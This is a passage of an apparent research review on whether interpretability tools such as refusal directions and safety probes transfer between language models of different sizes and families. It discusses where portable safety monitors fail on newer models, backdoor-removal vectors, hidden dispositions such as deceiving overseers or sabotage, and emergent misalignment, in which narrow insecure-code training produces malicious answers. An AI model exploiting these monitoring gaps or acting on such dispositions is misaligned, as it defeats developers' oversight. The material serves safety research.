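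In 2024, Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues extended the evidence to more complex circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to identify the name that appears twice and choose the other. The same types of component appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

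This is good evidence for continuity, but it covers only one model family and simple tasks involving grammar, names and numbers. Circuits for recalling facts, for instance, may change more abruptly. It is also hard to say that two models run the same algorithm when their attention heads differ, because the claim depends on how researchers summarize what the heads do. Work on modular addition shows that the choice of summary can greatly affect the conclusion.

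### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Neural networks small enough to analyse completely can learn it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two such networks to add numbers modulo 59. Both networks placed the 59 numbers around circles, but the researchers concluded that the networks then added them in different ways.

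On a circle, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$ and the coordinates $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. The constant $w$ is $2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step goes. For a clock face with 12 numbers, $w$ is 30 degrees.

The first method, the clock, adds the two angles. It uses the identity

$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. This requires the network to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, which attention can do. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the sum,

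$$\text{clock score}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The second method, the pizza, averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so its direction gives half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, half a turn away. Doubling the angle turns that into a full turn, so the answer is still correct. The pizza doesn't need to multiply inputs, only to take absolute values, which ordinary neurons do easily. Its score is

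$$\text{pizza score}=\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

To tell the two methods apart, compare inputs that have the same sum but different values of $a-b$. On a clock face, four pairs that add up to 8 give the correct answer these scores:

| Inputs | Difference | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
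| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pizza algorithm then gives every possible answer a score of zero, so its output doesn't identify the correct one.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with fixed attention, which can only add the two numbers' vectors together. When they kept a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula 75%. The clock formula fits fairly well even though this network doesn't use it, because the two formulas share a factor, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for a mechanism. In a second network, with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer depended much less on $a-b$. They measured this on a scale where values near 0 indicate the pizza and values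 near 1 the clock, and the first network scored 0.17 and the second 0.85.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers that are almost opposite each other on a circle, so networks that use it rely on several circles. The network with fixed attention had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers 26 apart are almost opposite on the first circle, where the pizza factor is only 0.03, but the factor is 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with all three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

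Zhong and colleagues also found that gradual changes in width or attention strength can switch a network abruptly from one method to the other. If that happened between two generations of a chat model, both might arrange their inputs on the same circles and answer almost every question the same way, but fail on different questions.

Networks trained on modular addition can also share a mechanism without having similar representations. Suppose two networks both use the clock, one with frequency 17 and the other with frequency 3. The first places 0 next to 7, because 17 times 7 is 119, one more than twice 59. The second places 0 next to 20. The networks use the same method with the numbers in a different order, but the similarity patterns of their circles are uncorrelated, so their CKA is exactly zero.

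### Are the two methods really different?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 or one of ten others. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

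In the networks, each frequency works like an imprecise remainder. It narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the frequencies combined leave only one. For example, an answer that is wrong by 7 is next to the correct answer on the circle with frequency 17, where it scores 0.99 and the correct answer scores 1. On the circles with frequencies 3 and 44 it scores −0.62 and 0.19, so its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer. A pizza multiplies each of these clock scores by its own factor but eliminates wrong answers in the same way.

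McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the simpler networks' neurons with fitted wave functions, the networks still answered every sum correctly in a wide range of settings. They also showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks closely followed this pattern.

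McCracken and colleagues deliberately describe their algorithm abstractly enough that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry it out, much as programmers can write the same search procedure in different ways. It also covers networks with very different numbers of features. A network with one hidden layer and no trained embedding of the numbers uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding another layer or a trained embedding reduces this to a handful, for reasons McCracken and colleagues don't know.

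A later paper by largely the same team makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks don't learn the clock in practice and that the two supposedly different networks do the same thing. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input, before the neuron applies its own function, is close to

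$$\cos(wa+\phi_a)+\cos(wb+\phi_b)$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are shifts that the neuron learns. Since $a+b$ equals $b+a$, one might expect the two shifts to be equal. If they are, the expression becomes

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\phi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb)$$

If the two shifts are equal, a neuron's input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. Two numbers then describe the inputs to all the neurons with that frequency, and plotting them gives a filled disc. If the shifts are unrelated, describing the inputs takes four numbers, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring.

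Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks Zhong and colleagues had trained. For one frequency in each, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and both plots were discs. In both networks, neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ was close to $b$, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the pizza algorithm. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a torus, so architectures still differed, but not in the way Zhong and colleagues had described.

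The reanalysis weakens the original counterexample but doesn't settle the question. The mathematical result rules out the clock partly by assuming a neuron formula with no products of $a$ and $b$, so it depends on how well real neurons fit that formula. McCracken and colleagues found a very good fit in the first layer, but they also found neurons with the combined term $\cos(w(a+b))$ in later layers of transformers. The two networks' outputs also differed clearly in how they depended on $a-b$. Both networks have discs in their first layers, so the discs don't explain this difference, which may come from how the networks combine their neurons.

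A similar dispute arose over a wider class of problems that includes reordering lists. According to McCracken and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a universal algorithm for this class, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues then found a different algorithm in networks trained to reorder lists under identical conditions. Both teams were explaining the same kind of network, so they disagreed at least partly about interpretation. When two papers report different circuits in two language models, the difference may also be partly one of interpretation.

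### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether models share mechanisms therefore depends on how finely one describes them. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which models can be alike, and how alike the two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues are depends on the level.

| Level | What has to match | The two addition networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Outputs for the same inputs | Both add modulo 59 |
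| Algorithm | Steps of the computation | Both combine several frequencies, but researchers dispute whether they add in the same way |
| Representation | Information in the activations | Both place numbers on circles |
| Implementation | Individual components and their jobs | No neuron in one need have a counterpart in the other |

Universality is almost trivial if models are compared only by their outputs, since any two networks that solve a task perfectly then count as alike, even if one has memorised a table of answers. The shortage of universal neurons suggests that universality is almost always false at the finest level of detail. A claim that models share mechanisms is therefore informative only if it specifies the level of comparison. A researcher who chooses the level after comparing the models can nearly always find one at which they agree.

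The best level of description is the coarsest one that still predicts what a developer needs to know. Knowing that a network has learned modular addition is enough to predict that it can add 4 and 4. Predicting that it may fail on numbers at opposite points of a circle requires knowing whether its scores depend on $a-b$, which the abstract remainder algorithm leaves out. Similarly, "the model detects harm and then refuses" may describe both a chat model and its successor. That description would help a developer decide where to look for a refusal circuit in the successor, but it would not predict which disguised requests will get past the successor, since that could depend on whether the model detects harm from a request's wording or from its consequences.

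The evidence for shared mechanisms is strongest at the intermediate levels of features and simple circuits. Within a model family, a linear map can translate many features between models of different sizes, and the simple circuits that researchers have traced often follow the same broad plan. A small model is therefore a reasonable guide to the features and circuits in a larger model from the same family, but a poor guide to exactly when the larger model fails.

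## What does a refusal direction found in many chat models show?

The fourth step of the optimistic argument is that the mechanisms models share include those that matter for alignment. Refusal is the most favourable case for testing this step because developers train nearly all chat models to refuse harmful requests, researchers can trigger a refusal at will, and in many models they have found a single direction that controls refusal.

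### How researchers find the direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, typically at the end of the prompt, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the earlier example of a layer with one neuron for length and one for harmfulness, the harmful requests A and E are at (−4, 1) and (4, 1), so their average is (0, 1). The harmless requests B and D average (0, −1). The difference between the two averages is (0, 2), which points entirely along the harmfulness axis.

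*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

These causal tests are needed because a difference of means always yields some direction, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose the researchers had compared only E, which is long and harmful, with B, which is fairly short and harmless. The difference would be (6, 2), which mostly reflects length. It would separate the two requests perfectly but reveal little about refusal. The tests by Arditi and colleagues make this kind of error unlikely. But the researchers built each model's direction from that model's own activations, so their results don't show whether the 13 models share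 a mechanism or each has its own.

### Moving the direction to another model

A more direct test is to take the direction from one model and use it in another. Marcus Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, after earlier attempts had given mixed results. They report that in 2025 Oozeer and colleagues moved refusal vectors and vectors that remove backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also report that Agarwal found steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones.

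Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. This gives 110 ordered pairs of a source model, which supplies the tool, and a target model, which receives it. The refusal test used only 100 of these pairs because Mistral-7B refused just 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so it could serve only as a source.

For each pair, they fitted a linear map from source to target, without labels saying which prompts were harmful. They then passed the source's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the target's activations, and counted how many of 64 harmless requests the target refused. Recovery compares this with the effect of the target's own direction:

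$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{refusals with carried direction}-\text{refusals with none}}{\text{refusals with own direction}-\text{refusals with none}}$$

If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried one, the carried direction produces 40 of the 80 percentage points of increase, so recovery is 50%.

The result depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map.

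| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |
| Ordinary questions plus 512 requests from other datasets | 88% |

Random directions recovered at most 1%, whether Armstrong and colleagues drew them in the target model or mapped them from the source. In one example, they asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming. It replied that it couldn't help with that information, both with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B and with its own. The Qwen direction had no such effect when they fitted the map on ordinary questions alone.

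A recovery of 102% means the carried direction caused slightly more refusals than the target's own direction at the strength tested. Over a range of strengths, recovery was 95% when the map's data contained 256 requests of each kind. Single runs varied more. With only 16 requests of each kind, 97% of runs recovered at least 80%, but the worst recovered 44%.

Differences in model size had almost no effect on refusal once the map's data included harmful and harmless requests. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Recovery was also the same within and across model families. Erasing the carried direction worked less well, reproducing 71% of the effect of erasing the target's own direction when the map was fitted on ordinary questions and 82% when harmful and harmless requests were added. The controls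 reproduced at most 4%.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences between maps to how well the training prompts cover the tool. A linear map can only learn to translate directions along which its training data vary. School mathematics problems differ little in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them learns almost nothing about where the target model represents harmfulness.

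Their coverage score measures this. Split the tool into components $a_i$ along perpendicular directions in the source's activation space, and let $s_i$ be the amount by which the training activations vary along direction $i$. The fitting method includes a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which shrinks each component to a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of its size. The score is the share of the tool's length that survives,

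$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

For example, suppose a refusal direction has two equal components, one for crime vocabulary and one for harmful intent, and $\lambda$ is 1. Ordinary questions vary in vocabulary ($s=99$) but not in intent ($s=0$). The map keeps 99% of the vocabulary component and none of the intent component, so $c$ is 0.70. If adding a few harmful and harmless requests raises $s$ for intent to 9, the map keeps 90% of the intent component and $c$ rises to 0.95.

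If the two models' activations correspond linearly, the score also limits how far the carried direction can be expected to stray from the target's own. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. In the best case, a score of 0.88, the average for ordinary questions, allows an error of up to 28 degrees. A score of 0.97, the average with 16 requests of each kind added, allows 14 degrees.

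The score predicted the results fairly well. Across 3,500 refusal tests, recovery averaged 99% where coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% where it was below 0.8. Coverage also helps explain why earlier maps failed outside the domain they were fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues found that a map fitted on one domain worked moderately well on new prompts from that domain, but in other domains it was usually worse than guessing the target's average activations. They therefore describe convergence as agreement within the regions a map was fitted on.

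A developer can compute the coverage score without labels from the new model, which makes it useful as a warning. But the score depends almost entirely on the source model. A high score means the prompts varied along the old tool's direction, and doesn't show that the new model has a matching mechanism. When Armstrong and colleagues kept the training prompts fixed, the score did not help predict which pairs of models would do best on refusal. If a successor refused in a new way, the score could be nearly perfect and the direction carried over from the old model could still fail.

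### How much does successful transfer prove?

One reason to discount the 102% is that the map is linear, so it turns the difference between two averages into the difference between the mapped averages. If the map has learned to reproduce the target's activations on the harmful and harmless requests, it turns the source's average for each group into the target's, and the source's refusal direction into roughly the target's own. This would happen even if one model detected harm by wording and the other by consequences, as long as both separated these particular requests.

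Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that carrying the direction over saves no labelling, because researchers could rebuild the target's direction from the same 32 prompts and recover 97% of the full effect. They still take the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. However, most of the 102% may only show that each model has a refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had already found. The 54% is more informative, because that map learned the correspondence from ordinary questions. It is an average of results that range from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

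Transferring a direction from another model is more useful when a concept can't be found in the target's activations without labels. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a direction that picks the correct answer to science questions. It recovered 88% of the gain from the target's own direction, whereas a direction built from the target's unlabelled activations did worse than the model's ordinary answer probabilities. The size of the source model did matter for this direction. The two smallest models were often poor sources, while every model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% of the gain.

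Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also worry that a flexible map can construct the target's own refusal direction. They therefore used a map that can only rotate the activations, not stretch or reshape them. They applied it between Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. In Falcon-Mamba, a harmfulness probe carried over from Llama separated harmful from harmless requests just as well as Falcon-Mamba's own probe did. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the Llama probe did worse than chance.

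A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, so it could line up two unrelated refusal directions, despite their argument that a rotation has no freedom to create a direction. Their better evidence comes from leaving out the hardest category of requests. The carried probe then ranked 75% of harmful and harmless pairs correctly, close to the 78% for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. Both probes weakened on unfamiliar requests, which would be a coincidence if they detected different things. Since the models handle context so differently, a shared attention mechanism is unlikely to explain the result, though shared training data still could.

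### Monitoring newer models

Bakker and Louizos's portable probes use reference prompts instead of a map to the target, so they avoid the problem of flexible maps. One test was whether a probe could detect when the monitored model's own answer was unsafe, as judged by a separate safety classifier. They developed the probes on six models, then tested them on three newer ones from other families. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the probe ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one, for two sets of prompts. Chance is 50%.

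| Probe and target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own probe, original six models | 94.9 | 87.5 |
| Carried probe, original six models | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Carried probe, OLMo-3-7B | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| Carried probe, Gemma-3-12B | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| Carried probe, GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5 | 66.9 |

The BeaverTails results for the newer models are uncertain because only 1% to 5% of their answers were unsafe. But the drop on Toxic-chat for Gemma and GPT-OSS suggests a real problem for developers who want to reuse safety monitors. Probes that predict the correct answer to a trivia question carried over well to all three newer models, scoring 90% to 94%, so the reference prompts work in principle and the difficulty comes from the property the probe detects.

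A larger model from the same family was easier to monitor. On a general knowledge test, a probe built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8% when applied to one with 70 billion, compared with 96.0% for a probe built on the larger model itself. A probe built on the larger model scored near chance on the smaller one. Even the smaller model's own probe scored only 68.2%, so the smaller model probably represented the correct answers less clearly. The transfer from small to large is encouraging for a developer whose next model is larger but otherwise similar. The failures on Gemma and GPT-OSS are more relevant if the next model also has a new architecture or new training.

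### One direction or several?

A chat model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond what the model can do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 55 to 65 degrees), and some were almost perpendicular.

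Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As Joad and colleagues added a direction more strongly, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. They explain this with features from sparse autoencoders, where all kinds of refusal share a core set of features and each kind also has more specialised ones.

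Erasing a direction showed differences that did not appear when it was added. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the groups where requests were vague or beyond the models' abilities. A single direction therefore doesn't account for all refusals.

This matters for the transfer experiments because adding a direction is a crude test of whether it is the right one. If many directions make a model refuse, a direction transferred from another model could recover 100% of the effect even if it corresponded to a different kind of refusal. A comparison with random directions wouldn't detect the mismatch. Armstrong and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so a direction that only made these phrases more likely would score well even if it had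 no connection with harm. A stricter test would compare the transferred safety direction with the target model's own directions for other kinds of refusal, and check which it resembles most.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by two other groups that found more structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, finding a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at a token after it. When a manipulated prompt prevented a refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

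The harmfulness direction is more useful for monitoring than the refusal direction, because it could still detect a harmful request after a model has been tricked into answering it. Armstrong and colleagues took their activations from the last token of the formatted prompt, which comes after the request. Their direction may therefore reflect the decision to refuse more than the judgement of harm. If so, its transfer would be weaker evidence that two models share a concept of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe is better evidence on this point, because they tested it on harmful and harmless requests with matched wording.

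The relation between two kinds of refusal can also be asymmetric. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that a model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge with requests it should refuse on safety grounds. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and its counterpart might ask for the number of a real private individual. Each request had a matched version that the model should answer. The two refusal directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

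In the same model, a probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals and their matched versions with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where chance is 0.5. The pattern held in all six models tested, three standard chat models and three variants with extra refusal training. Son and colleagues conclude that models first decide to refuse, and that later layers specify the reason. They kept only the 213 sets of prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

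This result shows that the directions for two behaviours in one model can be similar while a tool built from one direction largely fails on the other behaviour. It isn't direct evidence about transfer between models. Still, high similarity between the refusal directions of a model and its successor wouldn't guarantee that a monitor built for the old model works on the new one.

### Scale or similar training?

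The transfer of refusal directions may have little to do with scale. Developers train chat models of all sizes on similar examples of harmful requests and polite refusals, which could give them similar refusal mechanisms. Armstrong and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because recovery didn't depend on how far one model led the other. If representations converged with scale, we might expect large models to match each other better than small ones do.

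Refusal may need only a basic concept of harm, which even a model with 1 billion parameters could have learned. Recovery near 100% also leaves little room for improvement with size. Armstrong and colleagues transferred their correctness and sentiment tools between chat models and base models, which have had no chat training, so chat training can't explain everything that transfers. But they didn't test refusal in base models, which don't refuse reliably.

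For a developer who wants to reuse a tool, the cause of the refusal direction matters less than whether the direction persists across model generations. The 11 models vary widely in size, but they all date from 2024, so the existing results give limited information about this. To measure how much the direction depends on training, researchers could use different methods to teach copies of one base model to refuse, then measure how much of the direction carries over between the copies.

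### From refusal to misalignment

Refusal differs from the dispositions that worry alignment researchers most, such as deceiving overseers or sabotaging their work. Developers train refusal deliberately, with thousands of examples, and users can see it in the model's answer. Nobody intends to train deception, and a model might deceive only in rare situations that its developers never test.

Emergent misalignment is somewhat closer to those dispositions. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction from one misaligned model could suppress misbehaviour in others with different fine-tuning. According to Syed's account, all the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family.

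The same experiments also suggest that the behaviour can be produced in more than one way. A vector learned directly during fine-tuning also caused misalignment, although it was almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction (cosine similarity 0.04). A monitor that tracks only one of these directions could miss a model that became misaligned through the other.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer a misalignment direction between model families. He trained four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which led them to often insert code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. He computed each model's direction by subtracting the original model's average activations from the retrained model's.

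Within a single model, subtracting the direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the four models, and the result was less clear in Gemma. Syed also trained one model on secure code as a control. This produced no direction that separated its activations from the original model's, so the insecure examples caused the difference rather than retraining in general.

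The result changed when Syed transferred the directions between models through linear maps. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the transferred direction still reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46. But in all six, at least one kind of random or perpendicular direction reduced it about as much, so there was no sign that the effect depended on what the transferred direction represented. Syed suggests that the target models may simply be sensitive to disturbances in that part of their activation space.

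Without these controls, the test would have looked like a success, which is a reason to be cautious about transfer experiments that omit them. The failure is also limited evidence, because stray code is a narrow measure of misalignment, the models were small, and Syed intervened only at the final layer. He also fitted his maps on 115 prompts, so poor coverage might explain the result. Armstrong and colleagues cite the result as part of the mixed evidence, but they didn't repeat the experiment with better maps.

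Better maps may be hard to build for hidden dispositions. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, but they knew which requests cause refusals. A developer who suspects that a model sabotages work under certain conditions may not know what those conditions are. Without prompts that trigger the behaviour, the developer can't find a direction for it in the old model and lacks the data a map would need to transfer one to the new model.

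Researchers can study this problem with planted backdoors. Oozeer and colleagues transferred a vector that removes a backdoor from one model to another, but they trained their maps on data from that same task. In a harder test, researchers would plant the same rare disposition in two models from different generations, using different training examples, and keep the trigger secret from the people who fit the map. If a detector built on the older model then found the behaviour in the newer one, the case for reusing safety tools would extend beyond refusal.

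## Do similar representations determine how a model acts?

A developer who finds an earlier model's harmfulness direction in its successor learns something about what the successor represents. The developer still needs to know how the successor uses that information, because two models with identical representations can act in opposite ways.

Suppose two models have exactly the same activations at the layer described earlier, which has one neuron for a request's length and one for its harmfulness. The first model refuses when the harmfulness value is positive and otherwise complies. The second does the opposite.

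| Request | Harmfulness | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, harmful | 1 | refuses | complies |
| B: fairly short, harmless | −1 | complies | refuses |
| C: average on both | 0 | complies | refuses |
| D: fairly long, harmless | −1 | complies | refuses |
| E: long, harmful | 1 | refuses | complies |

The two models act differently on every request, even though CKA and the neighbour score are both 1 and a harmfulness probe built on one model works perfectly on the other. Stitching either model's first layers to the other's last layers also does not reduce performance.

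Comparing a later layer may not distinguish the models. Suppose the next layer produces a refusal score of 1 for "refuse" and −1 for "comply". The second model's scores are the first model's with the signs reversed, so the distances between requests are the same, and CKA and the neighbour score are still 1. An intervention does distinguish them, because raising the harmfulness value of request D from −1 to 1 makes the first model refuse it and the second comply.

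No developer would knowingly release the second model, so the example shows only what is possible. A more realistic successor would differ from its predecessor on a small share of inputs, for instance by complying with harmful requests that don't resemble those in its safety training.

### How far representation and function can separate

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how independently representations and behavior can vary in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their networks have two layers and no nonlinear step, so an input $x$ produces the hidden activations $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. Changing the readout $W_2$ changes the network's output but not its hidden activations.

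Hidden representations can also differ while the outputs stay the same, because many pairs of $W_1$ and $W_2$ produce those outputs. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the pairs that reach the lowest possible squared error on a training set. They assume that the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers, but they assume nothing about the data or the training method. In a task where the network had to give each item's place in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the items' hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant while the outputs remained correct. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they also rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

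Braun and colleagues offer a reason why trained networks don't usually look like this. Suppose a network has only two weights, whose product must be 1, as with (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Small random errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in the weights change the product by about $w_2\epsilon_1+w_1\epsilon_2$. The average squared change is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Solutions that withstand such errors therefore don't have needlessly large activations or weights. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions to a given task that are most robust to these errors all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data has this effect.

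Ordinary training often favours small weights, so this result gives optimists a reason to expect that networks that do the same task will have similar representations. But the alignment argument needs the opposite inference, from similar representations to similar behaviour. The formula for the most robust solutions shows why that inference fails. It gives the hidden activations $H$ and the readout as

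$$H=R\sqrt{N}\,O^\top\qquad\qquad W_2=M\sqrt{N}\,R^\top$$

where $M$, $N$ and $O$ come from factoring the best achievable outputs into $MNO^\top$, and $R$ is an arbitrary rotation. Now train a second network on the opposite targets, so that every correct output changes sign. $M$ changes sign and nothing else does. The hidden activations don't contain $M$, so the two networks can share all of them and give opposite outputs on every input, even though each is as robust as a network can be at its own task.

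### Agreement before the answer

Real language models might rarely use this freedom. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to measure how often they do. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main results come from 14 of these models, or 91 pairs.

In each model, Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. They split the layers at the point where a probe first did better than chance, which they treat as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that language models take in a problem similarly but produce their answers differently.

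The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The last layers prepare specific output tokens, and models with different vocabularies may do this differently even when they reached the same answer in the same way. Networks can also function similarly despite low CKA. Bansal and colleagues found scores as low as 0.35 between image networks that they could stitch together with little loss of accuracy. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

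A more basic problem is that networks with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than the trained models (0.612). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training drives models apart. But a score that is higher for untrained networks is a poor measure of what networks have learned. Chance may also have inflated the scores, because the models have more neurons per layer than there were problems and Usama and Chang did not calibrate for it.

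The same problem affects one of the paper's most striking results, that CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The two sets of problems differed in size, and CKA rises by chance when there are fewer inputs, so this result may not be evidence against a link between similar representations and similar behaviour.

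CKA was also higher on problems most models failed (0.897) than on those most solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. Even for the simple networks that learned modular addition, it is debatable whether they used one method or two.

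Usama and Chang's last test comes closest to distinguishing between holding information and acting on it. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another would answer correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models shared little usable information about correctness. Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or about one answer out of at most 70. In a larger test on eight models, with problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed.

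Usama and Chang interpret these low rates as a sign that models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe may predict whether a model will succeed simply by detecting how hard the problem is. A model can answer an easy question without using an estimate of its difficulty, so removing that estimate should change few answers. A better test would remove information the answer depends on, such as the harmfulness of a request that the model refuses.

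### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can study the same model before and after its behaviour changes. Chat training, for example, turns a base model that continues whatever text it receives into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* moved tools between four base models and the chat models in its main experiment. Tools for sentiment and for the truth of common beliefs recovered 93% to 101% of the effect of the target's own tools, and a tool for answering science questions recovered 61% to 92%. Chat training therefore changed how the models behave but left many readable directions recognisable.

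Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case because the training that causes it is so narrow. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code with an educational purpose.

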